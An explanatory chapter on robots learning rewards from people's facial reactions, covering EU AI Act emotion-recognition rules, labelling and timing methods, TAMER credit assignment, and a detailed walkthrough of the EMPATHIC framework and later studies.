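Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that organisations must do this no later than the first exposure. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* reports that the duty also applies when an organisation analyses recordings later. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives the example of a video game with emotion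 tracking, which could show a prominent notice before play begins and make it especially clear for children.

Researchers have more freedom, but according to a second article on Mondaq, the draft guidelines say the duty to inform applies again if a research system or its outputs are used outside research. If a company builds a product from laboratory recordings and it counts as emotion recognition, the company has to tell users about it. A decoder trained on people who didn't know their reactions were being used may therefore not work as well on those users.

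### The EU ban at work and in education

The AI Act also bans some emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images but left this ban unchanged.

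According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. "Workplace" includes any physical or virtual place where people work, as well as hiring, and "education" includes every level. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the guidelines are not legally binding.

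The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, not to property, and organisations cannot use the data for anything else. A factory might be allowed to stop a robot arm when a worker looks frightened, but it could not then use those recordings to teach the arm to sort. Consent is not an exception, so a worker's signature would not make a banned system legal. This fits the main reason for the ban, the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. The Hungarian data protection authority used similar reasoning in 2022, before the Act existed, when it ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices.

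The ban does not apply to a robot that someone teaches at home, or to a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions, an example from the law firm CMS. The Act classes emotion recognition in these settings as "high-risk", which brings additional obligations. The EU has postponed those obligations by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments.

It is unclear whether the ban covers a decoder that outputs a reward and never names an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act counts detecting a frown or a smile as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. A designer could argue that a decoder that turns lowered brows into a reward of −1 does not infer how the person feels. The argument is stronger if the decoder learned from records of which bin each can went into, because its output then describes the arm's action.

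On the other hand, the Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, and a decoder that predicts how much a teacher approves of an action is estimating something very close to satisfaction. The guidelines also treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion, so that companies cannot avoid the ban by changing their terminology. Whatever the designer called the predicted rewards, an employer with a log of them could read it as a minute-by-minute record of a worker's mood.

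A decoder might also fall outside the ban but still be subject to the duty to inform. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. If a decoder estimates what a person wants the robot to do, a regulator could treat that as inferring an intention. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban itself as covering intentions.

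Until a court or regulator settles the question, a company that wants its employees to teach robots in the EU would take a considerable legal risk by interpreting their facial expressions or tone of voice. It can still use button presses and typed comments, because the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data.

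## Labelling reactions and matching them to the robot's actions

A decoder learns from examples that each pair a clip of video or sound with a *label*, the correct answer, such as "good action" or "bad action". The designer must decide where the labels come from and which robot action each reaction belongs to. A better model or camera won't make up for a mistake in either decision.

### Where the labels come from

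Researchers can take the labels from the task itself. Cui and colleagues did this with Robotaxi, a game in which a bus drives itself around a grid. It earns $6 for picking up a passenger, loses $1 for hitting a roadblock and loses $5 for hitting a parked car. Because the reward at every step was known, the video of the 17 observers could be labelled automatically. These labels are correct only if the observers wanted what the game rewarded, so the researchers tied the observers' pay to the bus's earnings.

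Li and colleagues labelled reactions by the key that each museum visitor pressed while training Mario. A key press records the trainer's own judgement, even when that differs from the game's score, but reactions without a key press get no label.

An easier method is to show people videos and label each recording of their reactions by the type of video. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used two datasets of people's reactions. For the Bystander Affect Detection dataset, 45 people watched 46 short videos in front of their webcams, and 40 of the videos showed a robot or a person failing at something. Each label covers a whole recording, which lasts about 15 seconds on average, so a calm face before anything has gone wrong can also count as a reaction to failure. About 87 percent of the recordings are labelled "failure", so a decoder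 could be right about 87 percent of the time by always giving that answer. For the other dataset, Bad Idea, the label is each viewer's own prediction of how a video will end.

Researchers can also hire outside coders or do the coding themselves. Two members of Cui's team marked when the Robotaxi observers smiled, pouted, raised their eyebrows, frowned, nodded, shook their heads or rolled their eyes. They did this without seeing the game, so a crash could not influence their judgement. The team used these codes as an additional training target, not as the truth about what the observers thought. Outsiders may be poor judges of those thoughts. When six of the researchers watched the observers' faces beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three events from best to worst, only one did significantly better than chance.

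The remaining method is *self-annotation*, in which people watch a recording of themselves with the robot and rate what it did.

These methods can give the same reaction different labels. Suppose the arm puts a half-full can of soup into the recycling bin. The task's reward function counts this as a success, but the teacher frowns because they think dirty cans belong in the general waste.

| Source of the label | Label for this frown | What the decoder learns to predict |
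| --- | --- | --- |
| Known reward | +2 | What the task pays |
| Button press | "Bad", or none if the teacher presses nothing | Which button the person would press |
| Type of video | "No failure" | Whether the person is watching what the researchers consider a failure |
| The person's own prediction | "Will end badly", if the video stops before the drop | What the person expects |
| Self-annotation | Perhaps 2 out of 7 | How the person rates the action afterwards |
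| Outside coder | "Frown" or "annoyed" | How a stranger describes the face |

If a robot is meant to learn what its teacher wants, it needs labels that record the teacher's opinion, so button presses and self-annotation suit it best. Using the task's known rewards as labels takes much less effort and does little harm if people rarely disagree with how the task is scored.

### Asking people to rate the robot afterwards

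In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) tested different ways of organising self-annotation. They argue that people can report their own opinions more reliably than observers can. They cite an earlier study in which people who had interacted with a simulated robot judged it differently from people who had only watched recordings.

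Forty people had their pictures taken by Shutter, a small tabletop robot photographer with a screen for a face, but they weren't teaching it. Before each photo, Shutter took four actions, such as centring the person's face in the frame, telling a joke or turning its camera away from them. It chose these partly at random, so that it would regularly do something unhelpful and people would react. Each person sat for two sets of three photos, then used a video timeline to rate every action from 1 to 7 on photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value.

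Everyone annotated one set photo by photo and the other only after all three photos. When they waited, they found it harder to remember what had happened (an average of 3.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.08) and found the annotation more difficult (2.70 compared with 2.08). Stopping after every photo seemed to disrupt the session slightly more, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

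Half the participants rated all three qualities of an action before moving on to the next action. The other half rated all the actions on one quality before starting the next, which took 53 percent longer. With practice, participants annotated the second set in 24 percent less time than the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that people annotate often, rate all the qualities of a short stretch together, and practise beforehand.

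The researchers trained a separate decoder on the labels from each procedure and found no significant difference in accuracy, so the easier procedures did not produce measurably better labels. The ratings were reasonably consistent, since the sum of a person's ratings for the actions before a photo correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with their overall rating of the robot for that photo.

The researchers then trained a neural network on all the labels and tested it on people whose data it had not seen. Its predictions of photographic skill were off by an average of 1.16 points, significantly less than if it had always guessed the average rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment, it was not significantly better than guessing the average. Even its predictions of photographic skill may not have depended much on faces, because the network also received the type of action the robot had just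 taken. It could have learned from the actions alone that people give lower ratings when the robot turns away from them.

Hindsight may also distort the labels. Participants rated the robot's actions after it had taken the photo, so if the picture turned out well, they might have given a better rating to a joke that had annoyed them. The recording would still show an annoyed face, and the decoder would learn to associate that face with a good action.

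### Dividing the credit among actions

A label has to be matched to the action that the person was reacting to, but people take time to react. The delay matters little when the robot acts slowly. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, the TAMER agents made less than one move per second, so trainers could easily judge individual moves. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer pressed a key.

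TAMER handles this by dividing each press among recent steps. Number the steps backwards from the press, so that step 1 is the most recent. Step *i* began *t*ᵢ seconds before the press and ended *t*ᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, with *t*₀ = 0. Let *f* be the probability density of the trainer's delay. The credit for step *i* is the share of the delay distribution that falls on it:

*c*ᵢ = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *t*ᵢ₋₁ to *x* = *t*ᵢ.

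This is the probability that the trainer was responding to step *i*, assuming that each press responds to exactly one step. The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone set *f* to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that. The error that TAMER uses to correct its predictions then becomes

*h* − Σ *c*ᵢ · Ĥ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where *h* is again the value of the press and Ĥ the predicted feedback. Steps with more credit have more influence on the correction.

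For example, Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, assumed that a trainer's delay was spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. If the robot's steps last 0.2 seconds, the most recent step gets no credit and the three before it get 0.2/0.6, or a third, each.

The formula can also cover facial reactions if *f* includes negative delays, for people who react before an event they see coming. In the EMPATHIC recordings, reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. A frown could therefore be a reaction to something in the previous 3.6 seconds or the next 2.8. If all delays in this 6.4-second window are equally likely, the frown's credit is spread over 32 steps of 0.2 seconds, 18 in the past and 14 in the future, and each step gets 0.2/6.4, or about 3 percent. The robot also has to wait 2.8 seconds after the frown begins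 before it can finish assigning the credit.

The step that caused the frown then gets no more credit than any of the other 31 steps in the window. Because those other steps vary from one frown to the next, the robot can still learn which action caused the frowns, but only after seeing many of them.

A frown is hardest to match to a step when every step in the window is equally likely to have caused it. Cui and colleagues found that frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Suppose that half of a person's frowns begin between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds after the event and the rest are spread evenly over the remainder of the window. Each of the three most likely steps then has about a 17 percent chance of being the cause, and each of the other 29 has less than a 2 percent chance. A designer who measures a person's delays can therefore learn much more from each frown.

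When actions are slow, fewer of them could have caused a reaction, but the robot can still choose the wrong one. Suppose the sorting arm takes eight seconds to move each object and starts on the next one immediately. The teacher frowns 1.5 seconds after a bad drop. With the even 6.4-second window, the robot assigns a third of the blame to the bad drop and two thirds to the new movement. With the delay for button presses, it assigns all of the blame to the new movement.

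The teacher may also see an action begin later than the robot records it. Knox and colleagues had this problem when Knox taught Nexi, a wheeled humanoid, to move in relation to an object he carried. Nexi started moving a moment after it chose a new action, so feedback could be assigned to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for a trainer to see it and respond. A robot that learns from faces would need a similar adjustment.

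### Time windows in practice

Designers usually choose a fixed window of video instead of estimating a full delay distribution. Li and colleagues chose their two-second window partly because most expressions of felt emotion last between half a second and four seconds.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a detector that works without a key press or known event to start from. It checks the person's facial movements continuously and flags a possible error when more than half of the last four seconds looks like a reaction to one. If the robot is moving or has moved within the past three seconds, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Otherwise, the detector ignores the flag.

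| Study | Signal | Window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knox and Stone, Mountain Car | Key press | Actions 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press |
| Knox and colleagues, Nexi | Button on a remote control | Actions 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press |
| Li and colleagues, Infinite Mario | Face | 1 second before to 1 second after a key press |
| Cui and colleagues, Robotaxi | Face and head | Candidates from 2.8 seconds before to 3.6 seconds after an event |
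| Stiber and colleagues, error detector | Face | The last 4 seconds, updated continuously |

The windows are not directly comparable, because they are measured from different moments. Li's window finds the face that accompanies a press, but doesn't measure how long before the press Mario did what the trainer was judging. Cui's 6.4 seconds only set the limits for an automatic search, and the best model in that search used no video from before the event. Early reactions could still be informative, because someone who winces before a crash may still be wincing afterwards, so the later video can contain the same information.

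A longer window catches slow reactions but also includes more behaviour unrelated to the robot's action. The rule for combining frames also affects which reactions are detected. Stiber's detector triggers only when more than half of the frames in a four-second window show a reaction, so a half-second grimace cannot trigger it alone.

### Why delays may differ in public places

The Robotaxi observers sat in an isolated room, watched the bus and had money at stake. Cui and colleagues point out that people elsewhere are often busy with their own tasks. Someone in a station or a canteen may be talking or reading a message when a robot makes a mistake. If they look up ten seconds later, notice the can in the wrong bin and frown, the frown falls outside the 6.4-second window. The robot would then attribute the frown to whatever it was doing when they looked up.

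Delays can vary even between two tasks in the same laboratory. Stiber and colleagues tested their error detector with people who were working with a robot arm rather than teaching it. Its detections from people's faces or spontaneous remarks came an average of 7.7 seconds after the error when people were building a bench with the robot, and 5.4 seconds after when they were telling it how to pack boxes. The researchers suggest that attention may explain the difference, since people were not always looking at the robot while building the bench but were idle during the box-packing task. But the errors also differed, and everyone built the bench first, so they had more experience with the robot by the second task. Both figures also include the time the software needed to recognise a reaction.

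A designer who wants to use a robot in a public place should therefore measure the delays there and use them for *f*. If the camera can track where people look, it may help to measure the delay from when they see the result instead of when the robot acts.

### Anticipation as a separate signal

A teacher who sees the arm carrying a can towards the wrong bin may wince before the arm releases it. A label based on the task's reward would be misleading for this wince, because there is no reward or penalty until the can drops. Cui and colleagues suggest that a decoder could instead predict whether each part of a movement is *optimal*, meaning that it leads towards the desired outcome. Reaching for the wrong object would then count as a mistake. They labelled the sorting arm's movements this way to illustrate the idea, but did not use these labels to train their decoder.

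The Bad Idea dataset isolates people's anticipation of an outcome from their reaction to it. Parreira and colleagues describe how 29 people recruited online watched 30 videos of robots or humans performing an action. Each video stopped before the outcome, and viewers predicted whether it would end well or poorly while a webcam recorded their faces. The 865 recordings average about two seconds. Viewers predicted a bad outcome in 46 percent of them, so the two labels are much more balanced than in the bystander dataset.

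Because the label is the viewer's prediction, a decoder trained on these recordings learns to recognise when someone expects trouble, whether or not trouble follows. That could be enough for a robot to pause and check. Expecting trouble is weaker evidence of what the person wants, since people can expect a clumsy robot to drop a jar and still think it should try. The viewers also knew they had to make a prediction, so some of their expressions may show concentration rather than worry. The signal is also faint, and the organisers' own decoder did only slightly better than chance.

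An anticipatory reaction also needs its own rule for assigning credit. TAMER's usual delay distribution assigns feedback only to past actions, so a wince at a drop the arm was about to make would be attributed to something it had already done. Knox and colleagues describe preliminary work on a version of TAMER that accepts feedback on actions the robot intends to take, and they planned to have Nexi signal its intentions through its expressive features. A trainer could then discourage a harmful action before the robot tried it.

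## Training a decoder that turns reactions into reward

A designer can train a decoder on labelled clips of people's reactions. EMPATHIC (Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues) is the example to study first, because several later projects started from it. First, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the people's faces. Then a person watches an agent that has no access to the rewards, and the agent infers them from the network's predictions. As far as Cui and colleagues knew, nobody had previously tried to make an agent learn from people who hadn't been told to teach or react.

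### Paying people to care about a taxi

Stage one used Robotaxi, the game in which a bus gains $6 for a passenger and loses $1 for a roadblock and $5 for a parked car. The researchers tied participants' pay to the bus's earnings so that they would want it to succeed. Each of the 17 participants started with $12 in poker chips and spent it all on leasing a vehicle for three sessions at $4 each, so any money they took home had to come from what the vehicles earned. The researchers added or removed chips after each session, and participants exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card.

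Participants first drove the bus themselves so that they knew the rules before the researchers recorded their reactions. They also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about how well it performed.

The bus wasn't learning during these sessions. At the start and after each object it reached, it chose passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and drove to the nearest one by an almost direct route. At every step it also had a 10 percent chance of choosing again. Cui and colleagues expected stronger reactions when a bus that seemed to have a plan suddenly changed course. Because two of the three possible targets cost money, people saw plenty of mistakes.

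Paying people makes the labels more trustworthy but the reactions less typical. Someone who has just lost $5 probably reacts more visibly than someone who has watched a can go into the wrong bin. The participants were also a narrow group, mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28.

### Why the decoder doesn't see the game

The decoder receives video of the person's face and no information about the map or what the bus did. If it also received the map, it could learn that hitting a parked car means −5 and ignore the face. It would then make almost perfect predictions in Robotaxi and be useless at the sorting table, where there are no parked cars. Without the map, it has to infer the reward from the person's reaction, so a designer can try the same decoder on another task.

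The agent still supplies the timing by applying the decoder to the video from the moment it hits an object. The decoder therefore only has to determine whether the event was worth +6, −1 or −5, not whether an event occurred.

The disadvantage is that the decoder can't use the situation to interpret an ambiguous facial expression. If a person laughs the same way when the bus picks up a passenger and when it crashes, the decoder gives the same output both times.

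### Ranking the rewards by eye

The six researchers who tried to rank the three events from people's faces were doing the network's job by hand. Each watched one shortened session from every participant, with the objects disguised as coloured squares. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. Three objects form three pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3.

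A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guessing averages 0.

The six averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order. Only the best scorer clearly beat chance, with 0.57, or about 78 percent of pairs (p = 0.004). The worst scored −0.18. So the faces contained information about the rewards, but most people who looked for it, including researchers who had designed the study, couldn't reliably use it.

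The coded gestures help explain why. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with either gains or losses. Frowns were associated with losses and nods with gains. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems treated every smile as positive feedback, a rule that would have worked badly on these recordings. They also found that people's gestures followed very similar patterns around $1 and $5 losses. A decoder may therefore be able to distinguish gains from losses but not small losses from large ones.

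### Turning video into numbers

The researchers had too little data to train a network on raw video. When they tried, it did no better, even on its own training data, than always predicting how common each reward was. They suspected that they had not been able to tune such a large network properly. Instead, they reduced the video to a short list of measurements:

1. OpenFace 2.0, a free program for analysing faces, processes each of the 30 frames per second. It outputs 35 numbers for the action units, some for whether a movement is present and others for how strong it is, along with the position and rotation of the head.
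2. To capture nods and shakes, the system measures the rhythm of the head's movements over the past 50 frames, which produces 54 more numbers.
3. The system combines several consecutive frames into one by keeping the highest value of each measurement, a step called *max pooling*. If the scores for a lowered brow are 0.1, 0.1, 2.4 and 0.3, the pooled score is 2.4, whereas their average would be about 0.7. Very brief expressions therefore survive, but so do single-frame tracking errors.
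4. The decoder takes 13 pooled frames in a row, starting at the event. This gives it 13 × 35 = 455 numbers for the face and 13 × 54 = 702 for the head. It has to wait for the last of these frames before it can make a prediction.

### The network and its three-part loss

The network compresses the face measurements into 64 numbers and the head measurements into 32. It joins the two lists, passes them through four more layers, and outputs a score *z* for each of the three rewards. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

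softmax(*z*)ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The whole network has roughly 100,000 adjustable weights, which is small for a neural network but enough that it could easily memorise the examples from 17 people. To make this less likely, the researchers used *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. Here it switched off about 63 percent of the units in the affected layers.

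Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

*L* = −*y* · log softmax(*z*) − λ₁ *y*_bin · log softmax(*z*_bin) + λ₂ ‖*a* − *o*‖₂.

In the first term, *y* has a 1 for the true reward and 0 for the others, so the term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true reward. It treats all wrong answers alike. The second term considers only whether the event was a gain or a loss, so it adds a larger penalty for mistaking a loss for a gain than for mistaking one loss for another. The best version of the network used λ₁ = 2.

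For example, after the bus hits a parked car (−5), two networks might output (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) as the probabilities of +6, −1 and −5. Both give −5 a probability of 0.2, so the first term is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for each. If the probability of a negative reward is the sum of the last two numbers, the second term is −2 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.21 for the first network, which rated −1 most likely, and −2 ln 0.3 ≈ 2.41 for the second, which rated +6 most likely.

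The third term comes from an *auxiliary task*, in which the network uses the same internal layers to predict the gestures that two of the researchers had marked in the video. Each pooled frame has ten yes-or-no labels, covering the seven gestures and whether they looked positive, negative or neutral. In the formula, *a* is the list of 130 labels and *o* is the network's predictions. An event has only one reward label, which gives the network little to learn from, but it learns to represent frowns and nods from the gesture labels. The network does this extra task only during training, so the decoder needs no gesture labels afterwards.

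The researchers set aside one of each participant's three sessions for the final test. They used the other two to train the network and choose its settings, including the window length, the number and size of the layers, and λ₁ and λ₂.

Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict other measures of how well the bus was doing at each step, including whether the action was optimal and what its advantage was. None of these networks did better on new data than always predicting the average. Cui and colleagues suspect the labels, because two successive steps can have different labels even when the video of the person has hardly changed. This happens less with rewards, since steps with no reward usually separate one event from the next. The result for advantage is disappointing, because MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's deliberate ratings behave like advantage. But it is at most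 weak evidence that faces behave differently, since the labelling problem could have hidden the relationship.

### From one face to a belief about rewards

A decoder's prediction about a single event is too unreliable for the agent to act on, so EMPATHIC combines many predictions. The agent is given the three objects' values, +6, −1 and −5, but not which value belongs to which object. It starts by giving each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6.

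Let *m* be a ranking, *q* the object that the bus has just hit and *x* the person's reaction. The agent updates its belief with the rule

P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) · P(*m*).

For each of the six rankings *m*, it looks up the reward that *m* assigns to the object and multiplies the current probability of *m* by the probability the decoder gave to that reward. It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

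Suppose the bus picks up a passenger and the decoder outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for (+6, −1, −5). The two rankings that value a passenger at +6 each get a factor of 0.5, the two that value it at −1 get 0.3, and the two that value it at −5 get 0.2. The bus then hits a parked car, and the decoder outputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Factor for passenger | Factor for parked car | Product | Probability |
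| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.71, so the probability of the correct ranking, in the top row, is 0.25/0.71 ≈ 0.35. It was 0.17 at the start and 0.25 after the passenger. The estimate for roadblocks has also changed, although the bus hasn't hit one, because each value belongs to exactly one object. The probability that passengers are the best target is now 0.56, which is enough for the bus to start driving towards them.

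This approach only works because the agent has six possible reward functions. A robot in a kitchen would have to consider far more, and many of them would predict the same reactions to everything it had done so far.

### When the update misleads the agent

Cui and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the reaction is independent of the ranking, P(*x* | *m*) = P(*x*), because the person sees the reward. People would then frown equally often whichever ranking was true. But when the bus keeps hitting roadblocks, people will frown more if roadblocks cost $5 than if they earn $6. The assumption holds if the bus hits all three objects equally often, since every ranking then produces the same mixture of gains and losses.

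Another way to derive the rule shows what to do when the events are not equally common. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the reaction given the reward, P(*x* | *r*), but the decoder estimates the reverse, P(*r* | *x*). The two are related by

P(*x* | *r*) = P(*r* | *x*) · P(*x*) / P(*r*),

where P(*r*) is how often reward *r* occurred in the training data. P(*x*) is the same for all six rankings and cancels out. So the agent should divide each of the decoder's probabilities by the frequency of that reward in training, and it can skip this step only if the three rewards were equally common. The derivation also assumes that a reaction depends only on the reward, and not on what the person expected.

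The correction can change which ranking is most probable. If half of the training events were passengers and a quarter each were roadblocks and parked cars, a decoder that learned nothing from faces would output (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). An output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) after a passenger would then be slight evidence against +6 relative to −1, because the probability of +6 is unchanged while that of −1 has risen from 0.25 to 0.3. Dividing by the frequencies gives factors of (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) for the passenger and (0.4, 1.2, 2.0) for the parked car. The correct ranking then has a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the ranking that puts roadblocks first.

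Without the correction, even a blank face counts as evidence. Each time the bus hits an object and the person doesn't react, the decoder's output of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) doubles the odds that the object is worth +6 rather than −5. If the bus hit ten roadblocks while the person was reading their phone, those odds would be multiplied by 1,024, and the bus would start steering toward roadblocks.

The events in Robotaxi probably occurred about equally often, because the bus chose its targets at random. But its route planner avoided parked cars more carefully than passengers on the way to other targets, so the training data probably contained somewhat more gains than large losses.

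Multiplying the factors also assumes that the decoder's errors on different events are independent. If it consistently misreads one person, more events only raise the probability that the agent assigns to the wrong ranking. Two events in quick succession can share video, so one wince counts against both objects. A cautious designer could weaken every factor, for example by taking its square root. In the worked example, the probability of the correct ranking would then rise to only 0.25 after both events.

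Cui and colleagues also tested how well the method recovers from a bad starting belief, using pooled predictions from held-out sessions. The method reached the correct ranking from four of the six starting points. The hardest starting point gave 90 percent probability to the ranking with the two losses swapped and 2 percent to the correct one, so the evidence had to overcome odds of 45 to 1. With outputs like those in the worked example, that would take eight parked cars, and it would take longer if people's facial reactions to the two losses are nearly the same. The researchers recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

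### How well EMPATHIC worked

The researchers tested the decoder in three ways.

| Test | People | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New recordings | The same 17 | Robotaxi | Rankings better than chance (p = 0.0024) |
| Live learning | 10 new people | Robotaxi | 9 sessions beat a random policy; 7 ended with a belief that leads to the best behaviour |
| Transfer | 14 of the same 17 | Can sorting | τ = 0.70 over eight arm movements |

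The researchers tested the decoder on new recordings, using the session they had set aside for each participant, and the system selected the most probable ranking at the end. These rankings were significantly better than random guesses. They were still better when the researchers trained the network without gesture labels, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207), so hand-coding the gestures helps but is not essential.

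In a separate comparison on the sessions that the six researchers had ranked by eye, the network generally did badly on the same participants as the researchers. This suggests that some people showed little on their faces. A better network would not help much with them, and a robot learning from them would need another source of feedback.

The live test was harder because the bus had to learn from people whose faces were not in the training data. After each reaction, it updated its belief and then drove according to the most probable ranking. Cui, Zhang and colleagues show this process on video in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end put passengers first, which leads to the best behaviour. Two of the six rankings do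 this, so random final beliefs would produce seven or more successes only about 2 percent of the time.

But the bus's belief often remained far from certain, and it settled firmly on the two rankings that put passengers first in only three sessions. A random policy is also a weak baseline. A stricter test would have compared the bus with one that picked a ranking at random and kept to it, since that bus would at least pursue a consistent goal and would put passengers first a third of the time.

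Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers had to run this test informally at home with friends, who were not paid and did not practise driving the bus first. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse. This is plausible, since unpaid people have less reason to care about a simulated taxi. But the friends may also have guessed how their facial expressions would be used and reacted more helpfully than strangers would.

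### From the taxi to the sorting table

For the transfer test, participants watched a real robot arm handle cans, bottles and boxes. They earned $2 when it recycled a can and lost $1 when it recycled anything else. The arm repeated eight preprogrammed movements and wasn't learning. Each participant saw seven of the movements.

This task doesn't have the rewards of +6, −1 and −5, so the researchers removed the part of the decoder's loss function that distinguished the three and kept the part that separated positive rewards from negative ones. They interpreted the decoder's output for each pooled frame as a "positivity score". People seemed likely to react to a whole movement, such as picking up a box and dropping it in the bin, so the researchers averaged the score over the entire movement instead of a short window after one event.

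They then averaged each movement's score across participants and ranked the eight movements. This ranking agreed with the ranking by actual reward at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034). The decoder had been trained only on reactions to a cartoon bus, so the result suggests that people's faces respond to gains and losses in somewhat similar ways in both tasks.

The averages ranged from 0.045, for a movement involving a white box, to 0.163, for one in which the arm dealt with a red bottle and then a can. With scores this close together, a robot could use them to compare movements but not to judge one on its own, because whether 0.1 is good or bad depends on how people react to the others.

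The figure of 0.70 is also for the averaged faces of up to 14 people. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person, such as a habit of smiling at everything. A robot with one teacher can't average across people. It could ask the teacher to watch the same movement repeatedly, but the teacher's habits would remain in the average, and their reactions would probably fade.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody tested the decoder on a new person and a new task together. The people at the sorting table had all contributed to its training data, so it could already have learned how each of them looks when they lose money. The people in the live test were new, but they were watching the game that the decoder had trained on. A home robot would have to handle a new person and a new task at once, and these two successes don't show that it could. Cui and colleagues describe the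 transfer result as a proof of concept. They expect one decoder to be useful for many people, and further training on a particular person or task to improve it.

### What later researchers kept and changed

The two-stage plan does not depend on faces. Kim and colleagues followed a similar one with brain recordings.

Researchers who continued to study faces have mostly reversed the decision to keep task information out of the decoder. Zhang, one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors, also led *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), in which 60 people followed a robot guide through a virtual warehouse. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way, but the participants were not teaching it. The researchers also changed the source of the labels by pausing the simulation and asking participants to rate the robot from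 1 to 5. Because these labels recorded each person's opinion, the researchers did not need to use payment to align that opinion with a known reward.

They then trained programs to predict the ratings from people's faces and gaze, from the positions and movements of everyone in the scene, or from both. One of the better programs was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table gives its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

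| Rating to predict | Face and gaze | Scene | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Clear intentions | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Random guessing scored about 0.2. For predicting competence ratings, the face was almost useless on its own and added almost nothing to information about the scene. Human observers did similarly. Their guesses of the competence ratings were off by an average of 1.74 points when they saw an animated copy of the participant's face, 1.03 with a map of the scene, and 0.99 with both. The virtual-reality headset may have made faces less informative because it tracked only gaze and eye and lip movements, while lowered brows were among the more informative movements in the Robotaxi recordings.

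These results don't show that EMPATHIC should have included the map. Almost everyone gives a low rating to a guide that spins on the spot, and a program can learn this without data on anyone's reactions. Such a program predicts the average person's opinion well, but it can't detect when a particular person likes something most people dislike. For that, the robot needs information from the person's reaction that the scene doesn't provide, and in this study reactions added very little. When the researchers later tested a real robot with 45 passers-by on a university campus, they left out facial expressions, partly because the robot's cameras often couldn't capture people's faces.

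Another simplification in EMPATHIC is that its decoder treats each event separately. *REACT* (2024) addresses this with two datasets that record people's reactions and explicit evaluations over the course of an interaction. It reports preliminary evidence that earlier events affect how a reaction should be interpreted. For example, a person may react differently to a mistake after seeing the robot make it several times.

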